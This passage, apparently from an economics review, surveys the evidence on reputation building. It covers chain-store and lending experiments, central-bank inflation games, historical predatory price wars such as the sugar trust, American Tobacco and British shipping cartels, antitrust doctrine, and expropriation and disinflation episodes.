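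More than 80% of first entrants came in when the game had four entrants, and about the same share did when it had eight. Entry then fell, and from the third entrant on it was fairly close to 36% against incumbents that had never given way. Tingley and Walter count the early entry as a departure from equilibrium in both games, but this looks right only for the game with eight. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, an entrant randomizes only if the incumbent's reputation is exactly at the threshold. If weak incumbents start to randomize with five markets left, a reputation of one third must be below the threshold for four markets, so the first of four entrants should always enter.

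Over the four repetitions, weak incumbents learned to fight the early entrants more often, but in the last repetition with eight entrants they still gave way to the first one about half the time. They learned even less about when to stop fighting. Tingley and Walter suggest that this is because mistakes late in the game reduce payoffs less, so players are less likely to notice them.

Some of the late fighting is consistent with the theory. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet given way fought an entrant in the second-to-last period. Tingley and Walter cite this as evidence of fighting for too long, but with these payoffs, a weak monopolist who fought in the period before should fight again about 44% of the time.

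### A lending game and a homemade prior

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the same kind of equilibrium in an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who receives a loan either repays it or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more in that round by keeping the money, but the researchers gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repayment more attractive. In equilibrium, the other borrowers repay in the early rounds to look like these few, then default more and more often.

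After many repetitions, participants played roughly this way, but borrowers repaid later into the game and more often than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt explain the difference with a "homemade" prior, a belief that participants bring with them. The borrowers' behaviour would be rational if lenders thought that 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay, in addition to those the researchers had created.

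Adding 17 percentage points to the prior delays betrayal in the running entry example. With a prior of 10%, rivals start to enter when three markets are left. A prior of 27% is above the 25% threshold for two markets, so rivals stay out until the last market.

Homemade priors could also explain why Jung and colleagues' weak monopolists fought even when the experiment included no strong ones, but only if those priors were fairly large. With the payoffs in that experiment, the first of eight entrants should stay out only if the chance of meeting a strong monopolist is above roughly 15%. Tingley and Walter ran a version with a single market, where a weak incumbent gains nothing by fighting, and weak incumbents fought only 8% of the time. Some of those fights may have been mistakes, but even if all of them came from people who enjoy fighting, there would be too few such people to keep out the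 first entrant.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending experiment. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. They could not explain this with a homemade prior, and the prior they estimated from their own data was inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's. A homemade prior that reflected how trustworthy people generally are should have been similar in both experiments.

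### Why imitation can survive when the mixing rates fail

Early in a long game, fighting costs a weak incumbent far less than the income it protects, so the incumbent can see that fighting pays without solving the game. It would reach the same answer even if its estimate of that income were quite inaccurate.

Once mixing starts, the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and not fighting, so it loses nothing by choosing the wrong probability. At stage 3 of the one-in-ten example, only the entrants' reactions push incumbents towards the equilibrium probability of 1/3. Entrants would change their behaviour if incumbents as a group fought too often or too seldom, but they would need many games to notice.

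If the incumbent's income from a market without entry doubles from 2 to 4, a weak incumbent still fights at stage 3 with probability 1/3 in equilibrium, because that probability depends only on the entrants' payoffs. But indifferent entrants now stay out a quarter of the time instead of half, because a smaller chance of a larger income is enough to make fighting worthwhile for the incumbent. Most people would expect an incumbent with more to protect to fight harder and entrants to be more cautious.

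A different prior wouldn't repair this prediction, because it affects when mixing starts but not how often an indifferent entrant stays out.

A quantal-response equilibrium relaxes the assumption that people choose perfectly. Players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. A player whose payoff from fighting rises then tends to fight more. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) compares this equilibrium with a model in which short-run players learn from experience. Some long-run players understand how the short-run players learn and "teach" them what to expect, while other long-run players are always honest or aggressive. The researchers first measured the share of honest and aggressive people in one-shot games, so they did not have to infer a homemade prior from the behaviour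 they wanted to explain. The teaching model fitted modestly better than the quantal-response equilibrium on about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-period lending and entry games.

Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, add long-run players who look only at the current round. Many of Tingley and Walter's participants seem to have played this way. Nearly half of those in the incumbent's role never tried to build a reputation, and one advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Many others fought regularly. An average fighting rate of one half can therefore arise with hardly anyone randomising, if some people usually fight and others usually don't.

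### What opponents learn from a fight

In Tingley and Walter's experiment, most entrants came in once an incumbent had shared a market, but they were much more cautious if it had fought. Weak incumbents who fought in the first market earned less there than those who shared it, but more in later markets.

This is the direction that Bayes' rule requires, and early fights were more informative than in equilibrium. Fighting the first of eight entrants would leave an incumbent's reputation at one third if every weak incumbent fought, but would raise it to one half if only half of them did. Later entrants therefore had a better reason to stay out than Kreps and Wilson's entrants. It is harder to say whether they revised their beliefs by the right amount, because Tingley and Walter recorded choices and not beliefs. High entry in the first market may also have been a sensible response to incumbents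 who often gave way. Some entrants had another motive, complaining that the game favoured incumbents, who got 300 points when an entrant stayed out while the entrant got 95.

Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, tested the prediction that a reputation should work equally well against one rival with many chances to enter and against a series of different rivals. They found that reputation builders face significantly more challenges from a long-run opponent than from a series of short-run ones, in both a chain-store game and a game between buyers and sellers. A long-run opponent can use what it learns from a challenge, whereas a short-run player who tests the incumbent mostly helps later players. Bolton and colleagues also found that reputation builders behave more predictably than the equilibrium implies, so their records are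 more useful to an opponent than they would be if the players randomized as the equilibrium requires.

### Peasants and dictators

For taxation, the closest experiments use a peasant-dictator game. A peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant. The dictator taxes the harvest, either at a rate fixed before planting or at one chosen afterwards. Walters's undergraduate thesis, *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games* (1991), presents the game as a simple model of the temptation to seize capital. In *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, Van Huyck and colleagues (1995) found that letting the dictator commit to a tax rate before planting significantly increased efficiency.

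In 2001, Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters tested whether reputation could substitute for commitment. They had the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and varied the peasants' endowments and the return on planting. *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* (Duffy and Heinemann, 2021) reports that reputation was an imperfect substitute. Without commitment, efficiency was higher when the return on planting was higher.

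The threat of lost trust can explain this pattern. Suppose each planted bean yields 1 + r beans. If the dictator commits to taking just under r of them, the peasant will still plant everything. Taking the whole harvest instead gains the dictator about one more bean for each one planted, but loses about r per period afterward if the peasant never plants again. The threat of that loss is enough to deter the dictator if δ is at least 1/(1 + r), which is 0.8 when r is 25% and 0.5 when r is 100%. This threshold falls as r rises because future harvests become more valuable while the gain from taking everything stays the same.

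This design tests repeated dealing between two known players. The results provide little evidence about Phelan's predictions on gradual recovery and repeat offenders, because those predictions apply to a government whose type changes without being observed.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied responders who could commit before bargaining to reject certain proposals. Responders used these commitments to their advantage, but less than theory predicted.

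### Central bankers with two containers of water

Duffy and Heinemann ran a much larger experiment on inflation, with 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh and another 56 in Irvine, California. In the main version, one participant acted as the central banker and four others forecast inflation. The instructions described the game as water moving between two containers, to keep feelings about unemployment from affecting choices. The banker saw the average forecast before acting. Each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another, which works like a δ of 5/6. Sessions averaged about 34 rounds, divided into about six sequences, with bankers chosen again for each sequence.

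The banker's ideal inflation rate was 40, but the equilibrium rate in a single round was 80. Unemployment averaged 140 without surprises, and the banker wanted 120. Keeping average inflation at 40 gave the banker 1,600 more points per round than the one-round equilibrium.

This promise should have been easy to sustain. Given the payoffs, a banker facing forecasts of 40 could gain about 533 points by cheating, but would then lose 1,600 points, or 1,333 after discounting, from one round of distrust. The threat of permanent distrust would have been enough to deter cheating at any δ above 1/4.

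| Version | Average inflation | Banker's payoff, early rounds, as a share of the best possible | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker commits before forecasts | 45 | 87% | 92% |
| Banker acts after forecasts | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Same, with a non-binding announcement | 69 | 91% | 73% |
| Same, with the banker's action revealed afterwards | 79 | 70% | 61% |
| Same, with both announcement and action revealed | 78 | 71% | 63% |
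| Same, with shocks to unemployment revealed before forecasts | 75 | 68% | 65% |
| Same, with a committee of three bankers | 67 | 78% | 84% |

Inflation was close to 40 with commitment, but much closer to 80 in every version without it. In the main version, a random shock to inflation hid the banker's action, which might have made cheating hard to detect. But revealing the action afterwards didn't lower inflation, so poor information can't be the main reason inflation was so high.

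The forecasters' reactions are a better explanation. In the main version, one extra point of inflation directly raised the next forecast by only about 0.23 points. A banker who cheated when forecasts were at 40 would choose inflation about 13 points higher, so the next forecast would rise by about three points. The banker would then lose about 90 payoff points, far less than the 533 gained by cheating. Nobody had arranged a punishment as severe as the one in Barro and Gordon's equilibrium, which is the coordination problem Rogoff had raised.

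High inflation in every round is also an equilibrium of this game, so the experiment doesn't refute the theory of repeated games. It shows which equilibrium these participants came closest to. It also doesn't directly test Barro's 1986 model, because the researchers didn't bind any bankers to low inflation and there was no known last round.

The banker's announcements worked for a while. Forecasts rose or fell by 0.41 points with each one-point change in the announced plan, and people expected less inflation than they got. Average unemployment fell to 129, which raised the banker's payoff. As participants gained experience, inflation increased and most of the advantage disappeared.

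Duffy and Heinemann expected unemployment to vary less when bankers could respond to shocks than when they committed to a policy. The predicted standard deviation of unemployment was 12.2 without commitment and 16.3 with it, but the actual figures were 19.5 and 16.6. Bankers responded too little to shocks, and each new banker used a different strategy. With committees, whose members kept their role throughout, the standard deviation fell to 14.7. However, only one of the eight committees came close to the best policy. The committees also had more experience than individual bankers and could discuss their decisions.

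An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent (2003) had a more encouraging result. Duffy and Heinemann report that three quarters of its sessions reached the low-inflation outcome, though some later slid back towards high inflation. In each session, one banker faced three to five forecasters, who had incomplete information about the economy, and both sides moved at the same time. Duffy and Heinemann suggest that this timing may explain the difference, because a banker who hasn't seen the forecasts can't deliberately exceed them. In equilibrium, the banker could work out the forecasts without seeing them and would be just as tempted to create surprise inflation, but real participants may find it easier to resist when they have to guess its effect.

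## Evidence from markets, governments and central banks

A price war or a recession during a disinflation is by itself weak evidence of reputation effects, because other explanations also predict both. Better evidence comes from effects that only a reputation should have. If an incumbent fights to build a reputation, the fight should change the behaviour of firms it has never attacked, in other towns or later years. A fight that only drains one rival's money need not have this effect, nor need an ordinary fall in prices after new supply arrives.

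### Why not simply buy the rival?

In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) doubted that it made sense to start a price war to drive out competitors. He studied Standard Oil, which had a reputation for doing this with local price cuts. With 75% of a market and the same costs as its competitors, Standard would have lost about three times as much in a price war as all of them together. The competitors could also have closed their plants, left Standard to take the losses and reopened when prices rose. Standard could instead have bought them and earned monopoly profits at once. McGee searched the record of the 1911 antitrust case and found few refiners who had complained of local price cutting. Standard had grown mainly by buying competitors, including 123 refineries.

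McGee recognised that a price war might be profitable if it made rivals much cheaper to buy. He thought this unlikely because everyone would know that the low prices were temporary, but he suggested checking what predators had paid for their rivals.

A firm that buys out rivals at high prices encourages others to enter the market. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, describe how Adolph Segal built a sugar refinery in 1895 and sold it to the dominant American Sugar Refining Company, before it had produced anything, for at least $50,000 more than it had cost him. The plant reportedly lacked an adequate water supply and never refined any sugar. Segal started building another refinery in 1901.

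### The sugar wars

Genesove and Mullin carried out the check McGee had suggested, using the same sugar company. They could estimate its costs unusually well, because 100 pounds of refined sugar took about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and about 26 cents of other inputs. The company fought two long price wars against large new refineries, from 1890 to 1892 and from 1898 to 1900. In both, prices were at or below marginal cost for long stretches.

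In the second war, the company earned about $21.1 million less than it would have at the margins of the mid-1890s. Its president, Henry Havemeyer, then gained control of three rival refiners in return for guaranteed dividends of $424,000 a year. Without the war, those refiners could have expected to earn $4.5 million a year at the old margins, or $1.4 million under stiff competition. The table shows each possible benefit of the war as a yearly return on the lost profit.

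| Benefit to the sugar company | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Cheaper purchase of the three refiners | 4.4% to 19.3% |
| Less entry afterwards, if the three refiners still count as competitors | At most 3.2% |
| Less entry afterwards, if they count as part of the company | About 10% |
| A larger share of sales in a later truce | At most 3.7% |

The war made rivals cheaper to buy. The savings alone justified it if the rivals would otherwise have expected the old margins to return, but not if they would have expected stiff competition.

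The low price the refiners accepted makes sense if they expected the company to keep fighting, which was reasonable because it had been fighting for 18 of the previous 22 months. They are unlikely to have concluded that the company had lower costs, since everyone in the industry knew that costs differed by only a few cents per hundred pounds. Genesove and Mullin also considered whether the refiners had run out of money, but found no sign of pressure from creditors.

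The first war offers better evidence that the company was managing its rivals' beliefs. By mid-1891, Havemeyer had secretly acquired 45% of Claus Spreckels's refinery, the rival he was fighting. Prices fell again that autumn, and by early 1892 they were at or below cost. Meanwhile, the company was negotiating to buy three other refiners in Philadelphia, who thought the war with Spreckels was continuing. They accepted stock worth $10.8 million for businesses that could have earned $4.45 million a year without a price war. Many of them learned of Havemeyer's stake only from testimony in 1912.

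Reputation models also need a type of incumbent that would fight even if doing so did nothing for its reputation. Genesove and Mullin argue that the other benefits in the table could motivate such an incumbent. The returns were mostly too low to explain the wars, but a rival could not rule out that the company was fighting for those benefits. They admit that this puts them in a "rhetorical bind", since they have to lend some plausibility to explanations they have just rejected. The argument would also have held under quite different estimates.

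The company's behaviour between the price wars fits Kreps and Wilson's model less well. It let five small refiners enter without a fight, because cutting the price of all its sugar to hurt a small rival would have been too expensive. In the model, one such concession reveals that the incumbent is strategic, so every later rival enters. In practice, refiners seem to have expected the company to fight large entrants and tolerate small ones. Most entrants, including Spreckels, made money over the whole period. The exception was Doscher, which faced a price war as soon as it opened and sold a $4 million plant for $2.24 million.

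### Firms that the incumbent never attacked

Genesove and Mullin compare their results with a 1986 study by Malcolm Burns, who found that American Tobacco's price wars lowered the price it paid to acquire other firms as well as the victims. This is closer to what a reputation model specifically predicts. A firm that has not been through a price war has not lost money in one, so it should sell at a discount only if it expects to be the next target. However, the other firms might have lost value simply because American Tobacco was becoming more dominant.

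Some of American Tobacco's attacks can't have built a reputation for toughness, because nobody knew the company was behind them. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan describe in *Predatory Pricing* how it used Nall & Williams, a manufacturer it secretly owned, to undercut the Nashville Tobacco Works. Nall & Williams advertised that it had no connection with the trust and belonged to an association of independents formed to resist it. The Nashville firm sold out in 1906. It may have concluded that a small competitor had found a cheaper way to make tobacco, so Bolton and colleagues treat the case as a false signal about costs.

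Their main example of reputation is the Bell telephone company in Madison, Wisconsin. After a local company entered in the 1890s, Bell cut its rates by three-quarters and gave many businesses free service. The local company still grew to 2,500 subscribers in the city, compared with Bell's 900. But Bell kept its rates low for 13 years, almost certainly below its long-run costs, and the local company could not raise enough money to build long-distance lines. It eventually sold out to Bell for less than its shareholders had invested.

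Bell's thirteen years of losses in one small city are hard to explain unless it was trying to deter entry in other cities. Newspapers reported the rate wars widely, and the head of the Madison company was in regular contact with other independents. When another group later won a franchise in Milwaukee, it couldn't find investors. However, Bell had also put pressure on banks, bought up equipment suppliers and refused to connect independents to its network, any of which could have deterred those investors. Milgrom and Roberts mention a similar, more recent case in which price wars with Maxwell House may have persuaded Procter & Gamble not to bring Folger's coffee to New York City.

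### Shipping cartels and young entrants

The incumbent fought in all of these cases. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, also looked at entrants that incumbents did not fight. She studied 47 attempts to enter three British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929, on routes to South Africa, India and the Far East. The cartels started price wars against 14 of the entrants and admitted or tolerated the other 33. A typical war halved freight rates for about three months.

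The cartels mostly started price wars against weaker entrants. An entrant less than five years old had about a 36% higher probability of facing a war, and large shipping lines were less likely to face one. Wars were also less common when trade on the route was growing and a price cut would have sacrificed more profit. Scott Morton concludes that the evidence best supports the "long purse" theory, in which the side with more money tries to exhaust the other's funds. Letters between cartel members confirm that they meant to drive at least one entrant out, but either theory would predict that intent.

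She also tested for reputation effects. If a reputation for fighting fades, a cartel that has been at peace for years should have more reason to fight the next entrant. The time since the last war had no significant effect on whether a cartel fought. This is evidence against a reputation that needs regular renewal, but not against one that was already secure in 1879. The sample could also be too small to detect a moderate effect.

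The cartel's preference for fighting young entrants does not rule out a reputation motive, because an incumbent that wants to make an example of someone would also choose the cheapest fight. Strong entrants, however, might learn from such a fight only that the cartel fights weak ones. The data do rule out the simplest commitment type, a cartel that always fights, because the cartel spared 33 of 47 entrants. Sparing them did not lead to the collapse of deterrence that Kreps and Wilson's model predicts. Fighting did not reliably remove rivals, since only six of the 14 entrants that the cartel fought left.

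The entrants also had reputations. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton 1999) found that the cartels were 40% less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high social status. High status might have suggested that an owner had ample money or would keep to a cartel agreement once admitted.

### Proving it in court

American courts have been much closer to McGee's view than to Kreps and Wilson's. In 1986 the Supreme Court referred to a consensus that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Bolton and colleagues trace this consensus to McGee and to a 1969 dissertation by Roland Koller, who found attempted predation in seven of 23 litigated cases and success in four. A later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predation in 27 of 40 cases. Court cases are a poor sample because strong cases tend to settle and a victim that sells out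 to the predator usually gives up its right to sue.

In the *Brooke Group* case of 1993, the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that the defendant had priced below some measure of its costs and had been likely to recoup the losses through higher prices later. Bolton and colleagues counted 37 reported decisions under this test in the six years after the ruling. Defendants won 34, and the other three cases settled.

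Reputation matters for the second requirement because an incumbent that fights for its reputation recovers its losses only in later markets, where rivals stay out. A court that looked only at the first market would find no recoupment and might conclude that the incumbent couldn't have intended to prey on anyone.

Bolton and colleagues therefore want courts to count gains in other markets and later years. A plaintiff who relies on reputation would have to show that:

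1. the dominant firm operates in several markets or expects a succession of entrants;
2. the reputation reinforces some other recognised strategy, such as exhausting a rival's finances;
3. the firm pursued the reputation deliberately, as internal plans or repeated attacks might show;
4. potential entrants could see what had happened to the earlier victim.

The second condition prevents a plaintiff from relying on the pure Kreps–Wilson argument, because Bolton and colleagues consider a reputation for irrational toughness too easy to allege and too hard to prove. They also keep the requirement that prices be below cost and let a defendant justify a price cut by showing a legitimate business purpose.

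The cost requirement does not cover every price that can deter entry. Milgrom and Roberts note that an incumbent can deter entry if it can usually push an entrant's return below what the entrant could earn elsewhere. An efficient incumbent may be able to do that while charging more than its own costs. Leaving such prices legal may be worth accepting, because banning them would also ban a good deal of ordinary competition. Courts also have no price cut to examine when a reputation works perfectly, because no one enters.

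These ideas came closest to being tested in the airline industry. A large airline serves many routes from its hub, meets new competitors one after another and can quickly add flights on any route a competitor enters. In 1998 the US Department of Transportation proposed guidelines, which it never adopted, that would have counted deterrence on other routes as recoupment and replaced the cost test with a comparison of revenues. An airline would have broken the rules if it added so many seats that it gave up more revenue than the newcomer could have taken from it by filling all its own seats.

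The Justice Department sued American Airlines in 1999, arguing in part that driving small airlines off some routes had given it a reputation that protected its other routes. American won in 2001 and again on appeal in 2003, because the government had not shown that American's prices were below cost. The appeal court therefore didn't have to decide whether a reputation could count as recoupment. In an earlier case about a Philadelphia newspaper, a federal appeal court had said that predation for the sake of reputation "makes economic sense", but found that the facts didn't support the theory.

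### Governments that seize property twice

Phelan predicted that governments would betray trust unpredictably, regain it gradually and sometimes betray it again, and there are historical examples of all three. Bolivia nationalised the property of Standard Oil in 1937 and of Gulf Oil in 1969, and took control of its gas industry in 2006. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, invited foreign companies back in the 1990s and took over several of their projects in 2007. In both countries, foreign investors returned between seizures.

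The same pattern could arise more simply, if some countries are always more inclined to expropriate than others. Suppose half of all countries seize foreign property in 10% of years and the other half in 1%, and that these rates never change. A researcher who pooled the data would find a 9% risk in the year after a seizure and a 2% risk after 20 years without one. This decline would look like governments slowly regaining trust, even though no government had changed. To find evidence of changing types, the researcher would have to compare the same country at different times.

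A government that starts seizing foreign assets may be responding to a greater temptation rather than a change in its type. Oil prices were high in the mid-1970s and again in the mid-2000s, and governments in several countries took over foreign oil projects in each period. In Phelan's model, governments change type at random, so the model doesn't explain why seizures in different countries would happen around the same time. A rise in the oil price could explain it, because it gives all of these governments more to seize at once.

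Phelan's account of recovery might be easier to distinguish from rival explanations. In his model, production starts to recover without any fall in the risk of confiscation. If investors returned because a new treaty protected them, or because they thought the government had less to gain from seizing their property, the risk should fall as investment rises. Premiums for expropriation insurance could help show whether it does. An unchanged premium while investment recovers would be surprising under most other theories.

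### The disinflation of the early 1980s

Barro's model allows for a run of surprisingly low inflation and a recession under a committed policymaker. The United States had both after 1981. Forecasters repeatedly overestimated inflation, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982.

Later events fit his model less well. It predicts that expected inflation stays constant while the Federal Reserve's reputation improves, but inflation forecasts for the year ahead roughly halved by the middle of the decade. King and Lu's version can explain the fall, because their opportunistic policymaker also chooses lower inflation when people expect lower inflation.

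Doubt about commitment is also only one possible reason for the recession. Many wages and prices in 1981 came from contracts signed when people expected high inflation. Bringing inflation down before those contracts expired would have reduced output even if everyone had believed the Federal Reserve. Or people may have trusted it to pursue its target without knowing what the target was. Their forecasts would then have started too high and fallen as they learned, just as they would have if people had been learning about commitment. High inflation may also have become so unpopular that the benefit of surprising people, h in the inflation game, had fallen. The Federal Reserve would then have wanted lower inflation without being any better at keeping promises.

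In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, by contrast, the public could move from expecting 10% inflation to expecting 0.5% overnight, with no surprise and no recession. Rogoff thought such a coordinated change hard to explain. A long and costly disinflation is evidence against a sudden change of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a slower one in which some people changed their expectations before others.

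In May 1997 the British government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates independently, and the inflation rate implied by British bond prices fell at once. The bank had no record of independent decisions for people to learn from, so the change in institution seems to explain the fall better than reputation does. But people may also have inferred the government's type from the announcement, because a government that planned to surprise the public with inflation would have been less likely to give up control of interest rates.

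### Credibility since 2021

US consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0% the following year. Unemployment stayed below 4% throughout the second year, far lower than in 1982. Professional forecasts of average inflation over ten years never went much above 3%, and neither did the rate implied by the gap in yields between ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds.

A good reputation would explain why long-run expectations moved so little. King and Lu estimate that the Federal Reserve's reputation was high by then, and people who trusted it could have blamed the inflation on the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. This explanation works only in a model where outside events also affect inflation. In Barro's model they don't, so a single year at 9% would have destroyed the policymaker's reputation.

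Inflation might also have fallen with little loss of output or jobs because supply chains recovered and energy prices came down, which would have helped a central bank with a poor reputation too. Bond prices don't settle whether reputation was responsible, because the gap in yields between ordinary and inflation-indexed bonds includes compensation for inflation risk and for how easily investors can trade each kind of bond. The gap can therefore stay level while expected inflation changes.

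The reaction of long-run expectations to a surprise change in interest rates is more informative, and the 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Bocola and co-authors builds on it. People who were certain of a central bank's aims and its ability to achieve them would have little reason to revise a ten-year inflation forecast after such a surprise, so if they do revise it, they are probably still learning about the bank. The reaction doesn't show what they are learning, which could be whether the bank can keep a promise, as in King and Lu's model, or how much it cares about stable inflation, as in the 2025 model by Caravello and colleagues.
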